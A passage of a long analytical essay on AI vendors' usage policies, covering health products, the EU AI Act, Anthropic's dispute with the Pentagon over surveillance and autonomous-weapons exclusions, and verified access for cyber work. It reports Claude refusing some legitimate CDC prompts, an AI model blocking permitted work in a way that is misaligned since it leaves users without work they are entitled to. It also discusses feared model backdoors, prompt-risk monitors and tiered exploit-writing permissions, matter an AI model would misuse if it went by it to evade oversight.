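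The current wording, "building or offering AI tools that provide others" with advice, removes the ambiguity, because the person with the rash is doing neither. Anthropic's text is less clear. Its conditions apply to "anyone", its definition of users includes individuals on Claude.ai, and its medical list includes interpreting a person's symptoms to provide a diagnosis. Read literally, people who ask Claude about their own symptoms should have a doctor check the answer before they rely on it. Anthropic presumably doesn't mean this, since the conditions refer to delivering advice "to an individual who might rely on it", which suggests that someone else is delivering it. A headline writer could still repeat the mistake of 2025.

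### Vendors with health products of their own

In January 2026, both companies launched health products. Davidson and colleagues, who had just finished comparing five vendors' terms, saw a conflict.

The researchers copied each clause of Anthropic's terms, the most comprehensive, into a table. They then checked the terms of OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and xAI against it and added whatever Anthropic's lacked. The headings came from Anthropic and OpenAI. Using a vendor's own text as the template makes that vendor look thorough, so the resulting ranking (Anthropic first, OpenAI second) deserves some caution. The findings on particular clauses are more reliable. Every vendor except DeepSeek had requirements for high-stakes uses. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek restricted professional advice given without professional input, and Google did so in its general API terms but not in its generative AI policy.

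Under OpenAI's service terms, its products were not intended to diagnose or treat illness. On January 7 the company launched ChatGPT Health, announcing that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. Davidson and colleagues call the terms and the launch "somewhat at odds". Anthropic classed healthcare as high-risk, then released Claude for Healthcare, which connects to clinical databases and has infrastructure suited to American medical privacy law. Anthropic promoted it for uses including prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides in advance whether to cover a treatment. Davidson and colleagues describe this as a move to commercialise a field that Anthropic's terms treat with "heightened caution".

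Anthropic can reasonably reply that a high-risk label permits a use on conditions, and that a product designed for hospitals and insurers is a better place to meet those conditions than a general chatbot. The vendor knows who the customer is and can build the review step into the software, so that a refusal of treatment goes to a clinician before it goes to the patient. On this view, Claude for Healthcare applies the policy. The terms alone cannot show whether customers carry out the review properly.

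The reply is weaker for ChatGPT Health, because its users are consumers who get answers without a professional involved. OpenAI says that the product supports medical care and is not meant for diagnosis or treatment. But it also invites people to connect their medical records, and an answer based on someone's own blood tests is hard to describe as general information. A developer that built the same product on OpenAI's API would have to involve a licensed professional if the answers amounted to advice that requires a licence. OpenAI does not have to, because its usage policy binds only its users. It can reasonably argue that it has tested its own product more thoroughly than it could test another developer's, but the condition it sets for others is that a professional be involved, and testing does not meet that condition.

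### Declared purpose in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also ties duties to purpose, but it relies on the purpose the provider has declared. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The Act defines "intended purpose" as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. Regulators are to look for it in the provider's instructions, technical documentation, and sales and promotional material.

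Under the EU AI Act, a system is high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in the Act's third annex, which includes recruitment, credit scoring, access to public benefits and the grading of students. Medical software usually becomes high-risk in a different way, by counting as a medical device that an outside body must assess. A general chatbot has no single purpose, so it starts outside both categories. It can become high-risk if its vendor presents it as suitable for a listed use, or if someone else uses it for one.

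Under Article 25, a customer takes over as a system's provider, with all of a provider's duties, if it changes the system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. This expressly includes general-purpose systems. *The Role of Acceptable Use Policies in AI*, an article by the Irish law firm William Fry, refers to a user who makes a "significant modification to the intended use". The customer can become the provider without altering the software, because changing its purpose in this way is enough.

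For models, by contrast, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model as the provider of a new model only if it uses more than roughly a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few customers will ever reach that threshold, whereas any employer with a chatbot subscription can change the chatbot's purpose.

Once the customer has taken over as provider, the original provider must normally cooperate and give the customer the information it needs to comply. This duty does not apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms therefore gives a vendor some protection, but not if its advertisements recommend the chatbot for sorting job applications, because advertisements also count towards the intended purpose.

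Conditional permissions fit this scheme badly. Anthropic's policy allows the ranking of job candidates with a reviewer and disclosure, and OpenAI's allows automation in employment with human review. Neither clause clearly excludes high-risk use. A regulator might even treat Anthropic's detailed conditions as evidence that recruitment is one of Claude's intended purposes, because the definition of intended purpose includes "conditions of use". Anthropic could answer that it is restraining a use its customers choose, and that nobody reads an acceptable use policy as an advertisement. That is a fair answer, but a flat exclusion would be legally safer for the vendor, even though the conditions probably help applicants more.

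The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to include their acceptable use policies in their technical documentation, which the EU's AI Office can request, and in the information they give to companies that build on the model. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The requirement has applied since August 2, 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The Act does not specify what a policy must forbid, so a developer can comply with six restrictions or with 69.

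The high-risk rules were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but in May negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### A recruiter with a chatbot

A recruiter in Dublin pastes 200 applications for an accountant's job into a general chatbot and asks it to rank the best 20.

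If the chatbot is Claude, this is a high-risk recommendation, because "screening, ranking, advancing, or rejecting candidates" is on Anthropic's list. An experienced recruiter is a qualified reviewer and needs no licence. But reading only the 20 chosen applications is probably not enough, because the ranking has in effect rejected the other 180 people, and a reviewer who looks at none of them can't notice if the model has marked down everyone with a career break. Anthropic does not specify how thorough a "meaningful" review must be, but the duty to disclose is clearer and covers all 200 applicants.

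The recruiter could avoid the conditions by asking the model for a neutral summary of each application and ranking the candidates without it, since internal summaries are exempt. The exemption would end roughly when the summaries started calling candidates "strong" or "weak". Using the model to screen out everyone without an accountancy qualification is also exempt, provided it only applies the rule and makes no judgement about the person.

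OpenAI requires less. Ranking applicants is not licensed advice, and a recruiter who considers the list before deciding has supplied the human review. Automatically rejecting the bottom 180 would break the high-stakes clause. Another clause forbids evaluating people on "personal traits", so the recruiter can probably rank applicants by years of audit experience but not by how agreeable their covering letters sound. Either vendor could tell from the text that someone is hiring, but not whether the recruiter opened the rejected applications or what the applicants were told.

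The AI Act classifies systems intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. It exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks, but never where the system profiles people, and scoring applicants on their work history is profiling. If the vendor has not offered its chatbot for recruitment, on a literal reading of Article 25 the recruiter's employer has changed the system's purpose and become its provider. The employer would have to set up risk management, write technical documentation, assess the system's conformity with the Act and register it, even though it did not build the model and cannot inspect it.

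The literal reading is harsh, but it prevents the employer from escaping the Act's safeguards by choosing a less specialised tool. One could argue that typing a request is ordinary use of a general-purpose system and does not change its purpose, but then nobody would be the provider of a high-risk system.

An employer that buys software sold for ranking applicants is in a much easier position. The seller is the provider, and the employer is only a deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. The employer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and inform the applicants. These duties look a lot like Anthropic's two conditions, which already apply. The Act's duties do not apply until December 2027 under the agreed timetable.

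The two regimes also differ in who can invoke them. A rejected applicant has no contract with Anthropic and can at most report the employer to it. Once the high-risk rules apply, the applicant can also ask the employer to explain the system's role in the decision, and can complain to a national authority.

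## Anthropic's two excluded military uses and the Pentagon

An employer that dislikes a vendor's conditions can buy another model. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, went further. It demanded that Anthropic drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and when Anthropic refused, it declared the company a supply chain risk. These two bans were what remained of much broader restrictions on military work.

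### From banning military work to banning particular uses

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's policy forbade activity with a high risk of physical harm and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. A cautious reader could take the second example to rule out armies as customers, even for translating a repair manual. OpenAI then replaced the passage with a shorter ban on using its service to harm people, which still listed developing or using weapons as an example. It said it was already working with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, on security tools for open-source software, and that the old wording left it unclear whether such projects were allowed.

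The new wording let an army use ChatGPT for a repair manual but not to design a mine. It was less clear about work that helps someone use a weapon without developing one. For example, an analyst might ask a model where a militia leader probably sleeps, and a colleague might use the answer to aim a weapon. OpenAI later began requiring approval for national security uses, which lets it decide such cases one at a time.

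Anthropic instead wrote exceptions for particular customers. In June 2024 it announced that selected government agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. It kept its bans on weapons, domestic surveillance, censorship, disinformation and malicious hacking. Meta made exceptions for American defence agencies that November. By January 2026 Anthropic's policy for military customers also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

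The ban on domestic surveillance caused trouble before the Pentagon dispute. In September 2025 the news site Semafor reported that Anthropic had refused to let contractors for federal law enforcement agencies, including the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement, use Claude for domestic surveillance. White House officials reasonably complained that Anthropic had not defined the term. They also suspected it of applying the rule selectively for political reasons. In some cases the contractors couldn't easily switch because Claude, through AWS, was the only leading model cleared for top-secret work. OpenAI's policy at the time forbade "unauthorized monitoring", which left room for monitoring with legal authority.

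### The contract dispute

Anthropic's relations with the Pentagon were good at first, with both exclusions in force throughout. The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. Its counterintelligence agency had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

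In the autumn, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions. From December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

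Amodei met Hegseth on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were inconsistent, because the first treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. Lin later counted this inconsistency against the government.

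Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth banned military contractors from doing business with Anthropic. The formal designations came on March 3, under two statutes.

| Measure | What it barred | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, February 27 | Use of Anthropic's technology by any federal agency | Lin blocked it |
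| Hegseth's directive, February 27 | Any commercial activity between military contractors and Anthropic | Lin blocked it |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Anthropic as a supplier or subcontractor for national security systems | Lin set it aside |
| Exclusion under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Claude in the department's information systems, including through contractors | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, 2-1 |

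Negotiations continued nevertheless. On March 4, the day Anthropic received its letter, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". The two sides did not reach an agreement, and the Pentagon gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. On March 9, Anthropic sued in two courts.

### What the two phrases cover

Lin's order gives the contractual wording as "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare", and its account of the facts quotes no definition of either. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* refers to "mass domestic surveillance of Americans" and "fully autonomous weapons". These differences could change what the restrictions cover. Adding "domestic" may exclude an American living in Berlin, while "of Americans", which appears in both versions, excludes a French student in Boston. A gun that automatically shoots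 down incoming drones is a fully autonomous weapon, but it is hard to call lethal if it kills nobody.

The "mass" in "mass surveillance" could refer to the number of people watched or to the lack of a reason to watch each one. The second reading makes more sense of the exclusion. An investigator who follows 40 suspects under 40 warrants is conducting a lot of surveillance, but people wouldn't normally call it mass surveillance. They would if the investigator searched a whole city's telephone records to find one suspect, because that involves looking at thousands of people without a reason to suspect them.

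"Surveillance" could mean only collecting information, or analysing it as well. American law concentrates on collection. Police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, but federal agencies have bought similar records from data brokers without one. Amodei gave this example when he refused the Pentagon's terms. He argued that AI can assemble scattered records of people's movements, browsing and associations into a profile of anyone, automatically and on a huge scale. The exclusion therefore has to cover analysis, as the surveillance clause in Anthropic's public policy does, because excluding only collection would add little to existing law.

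Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as those that take people out of the loop entirely and automate both selecting and attacking targets. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gives an example from the court record of a system that "independently identifies and classifies an object as a military target", decides that the conditions for attack are met, and launches the strike. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 similarly defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. But the Pentagon uses its definition to decide which weapons need extra review by senior officials, while Anthropic used its own to decide which weapons Claude may not run, so a weapon could pass the Pentagon's review and still fall under Anthropic's exclusion.

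Suppose an analyst buys location records for two million phones in Texas, which may well be lawful, and asks Claude to list everyone who attended three particular protests. This is mass surveillance on any reading that includes analysis, because the analyst has no reason to suspect most of the phones' owners and the list identifies people. If the analyst asks only how traffic near an army base changes by the hour, the answer reveals nothing about any particular person, and the exclusion probably doesn't apply. A search for foreign agents in records that also include Americans is harder to classify. One of Anthropic's concerns was that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended", but it's unclear whether "mass surveillance of Americans" covers unintended results.

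Suppose Claude ranks 300 possible targets and an officer approves each strike. This is not fully autonomous under either side's definition, because a person decides whether to attack. The exclusion does not cover it even if approval has become a formality, with the officer spending ten seconds on each target and never rejecting one. Anthropic's public policy requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" a ranking of job applicants, but the phrase "lethal autonomous warfare" sets no such standard for an officer reviewing a ranking of targets.

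Claude's use through a contractor led to a dispute. The Pentagon got Claude through partners such as Palantir, a data analysis company, and those partners had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes media reports, which Anthropic put into the record, that it had raised concerns with Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in the January 3 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the contractor's terms "clearly permitted" the use in question.

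Based on the wording alone, Michael was probably right. Using a model to help prepare a raid is neither mass surveillance of Americans nor letting a weapon choose its own targets. Amodei also told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. The episode still worried officials because a company two steps removed from the operation had asked about it.

### Who should set the limit

Hegseth argues that Congress, the courts and the commander-in-chief decide what the military may do, and that a company selling it software has no democratic mandate to add rules. If each vendor kept its own list of restrictions, an officer would need to know which model was running before knowing which lawful orders the model could help carry out. Thayer, who supported the government in the D.C. Circuit, similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a vendor creates operational uncertainty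 when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic replied that it was not making military decisions. In a January email, Amodei wrote that the company's proposals came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". This is a good answer on autonomous weapons, because a weapon can be legal even if Claude is not reliable enough to run it, and Anthropic has tested Claude more than anyone. A maker of aircraft parts can likewise refuse to certify a part for a use it was not designed for.

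The answer works less well for surveillance. Anthropic did argue that Claude might collect too much, but its main objection was that existing law did not foresee what AI makes possible. That is an argument about what the law should be, and the Pentagon could fairly say that Congress should hear it. In a letter published by the Foundation for American Innovation, defence and AI leaders took Anthropic's side against the designation but also held that Congress should set these limits, "not the outcome of a contract dispute". Until Congress does so, however, "any lawful use" settles the question in favour of whoever wants to buy the data.

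According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If so, the exclusions would have barely limited its work in practice, and the dispute was mostly about who has the right to decide how Claude is used. The Pentagon might answer that vague exclusions discourage legitimate work that resembles the prohibited uses, such as the search for foreign agents. A clearer definition would have met that objection, whereas an "any lawful use" clause would remove the exclusions altogether.

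### Could Anthropic stop a system in mid-operation?

Michael made the security case against Anthropic in a four-page memorandum of March 2. He warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", that the model might contain "hidden biases or backdoors", and that it could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data.

The evidence before Lin contradicted much of this. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model after handing it over to the Pentagon or its contractor. A deployed model doesn't change by itself. Updating it means replacing it with a new model, which the cloud company and the Pentagon first test and then approve. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

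Anthropic therefore could not have enforced the two exclusions by technical means either. Lin described them as "a purely contractual limit". If an officer had used Claude to search the Texas phone records, Anthropic would have learned of it only if someone told it, as happened with the Venezuelan operation. The people who might tell it include employees of contractors, who have an obvious interest in keeping the Pentagon as a customer.

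The government fell back on the narrower argument that Anthropic could train its "moral and policy judgments" into a future model before delivering it, and that the Pentagon might not notice. The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted a version of this. Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion as saying that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", so it will need new versions, and Anthropic shapes each of them. The majority also noted that restrictions built into Claude had already stopped it from doing tasks for government users.

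The record before Lin contains one such case, from 2025, when the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Unexpected refusals are a weakness in a military tool, and testing won't find all of them. But removing the two exclusions from the contract would not have prevented the refusals at the CDC. Every developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Lin noted that the government conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only the government's claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

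Michael's best argument concerned exceptions to the exclusions. He stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 4 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" to get one. No commander would want to depend on calling a vendor during an attack. A flat exclusion is easier to plan around, because the commander knows beforehand that Claude is unavailable for that task and can use something else.

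### What other vendors accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of Hegseth's directive and published some of the wording. The contract allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It also bars "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with the existing surveillance laws it lists.

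These clauses mostly restate limits that already bind the Pentagon. The analyst with the Texas phone records could argue that the monitoring is constrained because it complies with every law on the list. Critics immediately made this objection, and in early March OpenAI and the Pentagon added a sentence saying the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". Another sentence extends the ban to deliberate tracking with commercially acquired personal information. The amended text is more explicit about bought data than Anthropic's phrase, but it still begins with "consistent with applicable laws", and the word "intentionally" could permit a search that turns up Americans by accident.

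The weapons clause has no similar amendment. It forbids what Pentagon policy forbids, and the Pentagon can change its policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so a later change would not loosen it. The text partly supports this, because it cites Directive 3000.09 by date, but it refers to "Department policy" without a date.

OpenAI relies more on technical control than Anthropic did. It runs its models only in the cloud, keeps its own safety software in place, and involves staff with security clearances. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. Safety software can catch a request to aim a weapon, but it has more trouble with a list of phone numbers when nothing shows where they came from or what they are for. Still, OpenAI can see more than Anthropic could. A vendor that runs the model itself is also better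 placed to interfere during an operation than one that has handed it over. The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's arrangement, which makes its stated fear that Anthropic might interfere harder to believe.

Google's terms are known only from press reports. The Information reported in April 2026 that Google's classified agreement allows any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly states that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. According to Axios, Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard in February.

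| | List of protesters from bought phone records | Weapon that selects and attacks targets alone |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's exclusions | Forbidden, if analysis counts as surveillance | Forbidden |
| OpenAI, as first published | Allowed wherever surveillance law allows it | Forbidden where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| OpenAI, as amended | Forbidden if the tracking of Americans is deliberate | Unchanged |
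| Google, as reported | Not an intended use, but Google has no veto | Not an intended use without human oversight, but Google has no veto |
| xAI, as reported | Allowed if lawful | Allowed if lawful |

Civilian agencies may follow the Pentagon. MacCleery (2026) reported in March on draft guidelines from the administration, under which any AI company that works with federal agencies would have to give up the same restrictions or lose its access to the government.

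### Two statutes and two rulings

The Pentagon had used two laws that give the danger similar names but define it differently. Section 3252 of Title 10, which Congress passed in 2010, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security, covers a wider range of information technology and the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to deny or disrupt its function. Both laws require a written finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under section 4713, so Anthropic had to sue twice.

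On August 27, 2026, Lin ruled without a trial because she found no dispute about the facts that mattered. She held that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk, that the designation was arbitrary, and that the government had denied the company a hearing before punishing it. The record did not show which less intrusive measures Hegseth had considered. The statute also did not allow him to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

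Lin also ruled for Anthropic on free speech. She held that Amodei's public statements about surveillance and weapons were protected and that the government had punished Anthropic for them. Michael's memorandum gave the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling the company untrustworthy, and the first threat came after the dispute had become public. The government also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said. Lin reasoned that, if so, signing the contract would not have removed the risk, so the refusal to sign could not explain the designation.

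Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor. She did not hold that it must accept vendors' restrictions, and her preliminary order in March had already left it free to stop using Claude.

In the D.C. Circuit's September 25 ruling, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion that Claude presented a risk under section 4713. The decision depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The majority read the word as requiring no bad motive, writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and a refusal denies the user a function, the majority treated an openly declared restriction as a form of manipulation. It also relied on the Venezuelan episode, which it described as a dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude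 in an ongoing operation. Lin had found that the record did not show what the Anthropic executive was concerned about.

Hegseth was required to consider less intrusive measures, but the majority accepted that he could make "a clean break" instead of examining every use of Claude by every contractor. It held that any failure to give notice was harmless because Anthropic later had a chance to respond and lost. The majority also disagreed with Lin on free speech, concluding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for the company's views on regulating AI. The February deadline supports the majority's view because it concerned only that term, though Michael's references to the press support Lin's.

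Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny reports that she read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that it requires deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

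Henderson's reading seems better suited to a list that begins with sabotage. The majority's reading would cover practically every AI developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. Only the Secretary's judgement would then determine which of them count as security risks. The majority could answer that the statute lets him make that judgement, provided he makes written findings. But the majority accepted the clean break, which suggests that courts will not examine those findings closely.

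The statutes allow both rulings to stand, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that government lawyers told Lin's court that contractors could still use Claude for commercial and other federal work, and even as a general tool for writing military software. Those assurances concerned section 3252, but the surviving exclusion rests on section 4713, so contractors would be unwise to rely on the assurances for defence work.

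### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that he skipped the notice Congress required. Frazier, in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe the threats it had in mind. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians also urged the court to rehear it.

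As of November 20, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that it probably would, pointing to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The exclusion under section 4713 remains in force. Other parts of the government have kept working with Anthropic. Lin's order cites April news reports that the National Security Agency, which is itself part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying the company's Mythos model.

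## Hacking skills and access by verified users

Anthropic initially gave Mythos, the model the National Security Agency began deploying during the Pentagon dispute, to only a small group of organisations, which were to use its hacking skills for defence. The user's identity matters far more for hacking requests than for a request to make a biological virus more lethal, because attackers and defenders do the same work until the last step.

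Suppose a hospital takes bookings through a website. A tester hired by the hospital and a criminal who wants to extort money from it both start by looking for a flaw in the site's software. Both then need to know whether an outsider could use the flaw to get in, and the surest way to find out is to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to get in. The tester then reports the flaw, while the criminal breaks in, so a model that helps with everything except the break-in has already done most of the criminal's work.

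A vendor that allows the search for flaws but forbids exploits would hinder defenders, who need both. Cantina, a security start-up, calls finding a flaw "the easy part" and says the hard part is proving that it is exploitable and that the fix holds. Security teams may have thousands of alerts, and a team that can't test them doesn't know which flaws to fix first.

### Forbidden, dual-use and ordinary requests

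In July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divided the requests its classifiers block into two categories. "Prohibited use" covered activities that are almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. "High Risk Dual use" covered work with legitimate defensive applications, such as exploiting vulnerabilities or developing offensive security tools. The classifiers blocked both by default and left other security work open to everyone. Verified defenders could get only the dual-use blocks lifted.

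In October Anthropic split the dual-use grade into three levels of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes them as follows. (A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system.)

| Kind of work | Unverified users | Verified users |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing code, patching known flaws, sorting security alerts | Allowed | Allowed |
| Analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Classifiers may block it | Defense Access |
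| Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and offensive tools | Classifiers block it by default | Red Team Access |
| Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids or flight systems | Classifiers block it by default | Specialized Access |
| Mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, extortion, physical damage, election interference | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Anthropic also forbids, at every level, any request with "stated malicious intent", but this only catches people who reveal their intent. The October version of Anthropic's guide lets all users look for vulnerabilities in their "own source code", although a model usually can't determine who owns the code. Some dual-use work therefore remains in the ordinary grade, probably because blocking it would make Claude much less useful to programmers.

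OpenAI relies more on whether the work is authorised. Its general policy forbids "malicious or abusive cyber activity". For verified users, OpenAI adds that dual-use work becomes abuse when someone does it with malicious intent, without permission, or beyond the permission given. If a hospital hires a tester to examine only its booking site, running the same test on its payroll server is abuse. OpenAI would have to see the tester's contract to know that the payroll server was off limits.

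GPT-5.5 can answer the same request differently depending on whether OpenAI has approved the customer. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request for a working exploit for a publicly documented flaw in a web framework. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered to write a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. When the user had verified access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on.

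The next request was to run the exploit against a live address. GPT-5.5 refused even when the user had verified access, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for specialised work, built the attack and used it to break into a test machine. The request did not show that the user owned the address or had permission to attack it.

OpenAI did not intend GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5. It mainly trained the model to refuse less, so approved users gained permission more than skill. That changed in November, when OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a more capable model. OpenAI also trained this model to stay within the scope that researchers set, which should help when a tester strays onto the payroll server by accident but is less likely to help when a tester lies about the scope.

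OpenAI says its safety systems may block a request by stopping it, slowing it down or sending it to a fallback model, and that the model itself may decline. Approval reduces these blocks but does not eliminate them.

### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that could work on its own for hours or days (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*). The programme is now called Daybreak. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, OpenAI added the programme's two tiers, Blue and Red, in August 2026.

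Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be adults with a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key, so an attacker can't get in with a stolen password alone. Organisations can apply for either tier. OpenAI checks the applicant's identity and basic company details, and asks what security work the organisation does and how it plans to use the models. Red requires stronger verification and tighter access controls.

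Blue reduces refusals for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches. Red extends this to penetration tests and exploit development, and gives access to OpenAI's specialised cyber models, although GPT-6 Cyber needs further approval. Blue doesn't change the safeguards on OpenAI's newest models, so a Blue user of GPT-6.2 Astra has to switch to an older model, such as GPT-6 Sol, to see fewer refusals.

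Customers can use both tiers on Amazon Bedrock if OpenAI itself has approved them, but the models listed there are from the older GPT-5.6 generation. Members may test a client's system with the client's explicit permission, but they may not let the client use the model through them. This limits use of the model to people in the organisation OpenAI has checked.

The contract is harsher on misuse than OpenAI's ordinary terms. OpenAI treats a false answer on the application as a material breach. It may suspend or end access without a refund, and a customer that breaks the rules must cover any resulting third-party claims, without the usual limits on its liability. These penalties give companies a strong reason to supervise their testers. They will not deter a criminal who has applied under a false name, so stopping one depends on the identity check.

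Government agencies can join a separate version of the programme that is for defensive work and expressly excludes offensive operations. This exclusion applies only to this programme, not to OpenAI's classified contract with the Pentagon.

### From selected organisations to Mythos by application

Anthropic first gave access to a much smaller group of organisations. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that Project Glasswing, launched in April, gave these organisations Claude Mythos Preview and then its successor, Mythos 5. In August Anthropic also put Mythos 5 into Claude Security, its own security product, and announced that partners' defence tools would include it later.

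Since October, verified users at every level have been able to use Mythos models, including independent researchers on ordinary paid plans. Anthropic is moving the Glasswing members into Specialized Access, and they don't need new approval for current models. The restriction, which used to determine which organisations could use Mythos at all, now mostly limits what each verified user may do with it.

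For Defense Access, an individual needs a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its registration details, describes its security work and attests that it protects its accounts in specified ways.

Red Team Access is open only to organisations, for up to 75 people each. A company's own testing team must name its leader, document the company's security programme and show evidence of skill, such as professional certificates. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. This confirmation is the closest Anthropic comes to checking that tests are approved, but it is a promise about future tests, and Anthropic doesn't see the approval for each one.

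Anthropic limits Specialized Access to 25 people per organisation. Applicants must show that they are authorised to test critical systems and explain which of their work the Red Team level still blocks. Anthropic reviews each application "in collaboration with the US government", which declared Anthropic a supply chain risk.

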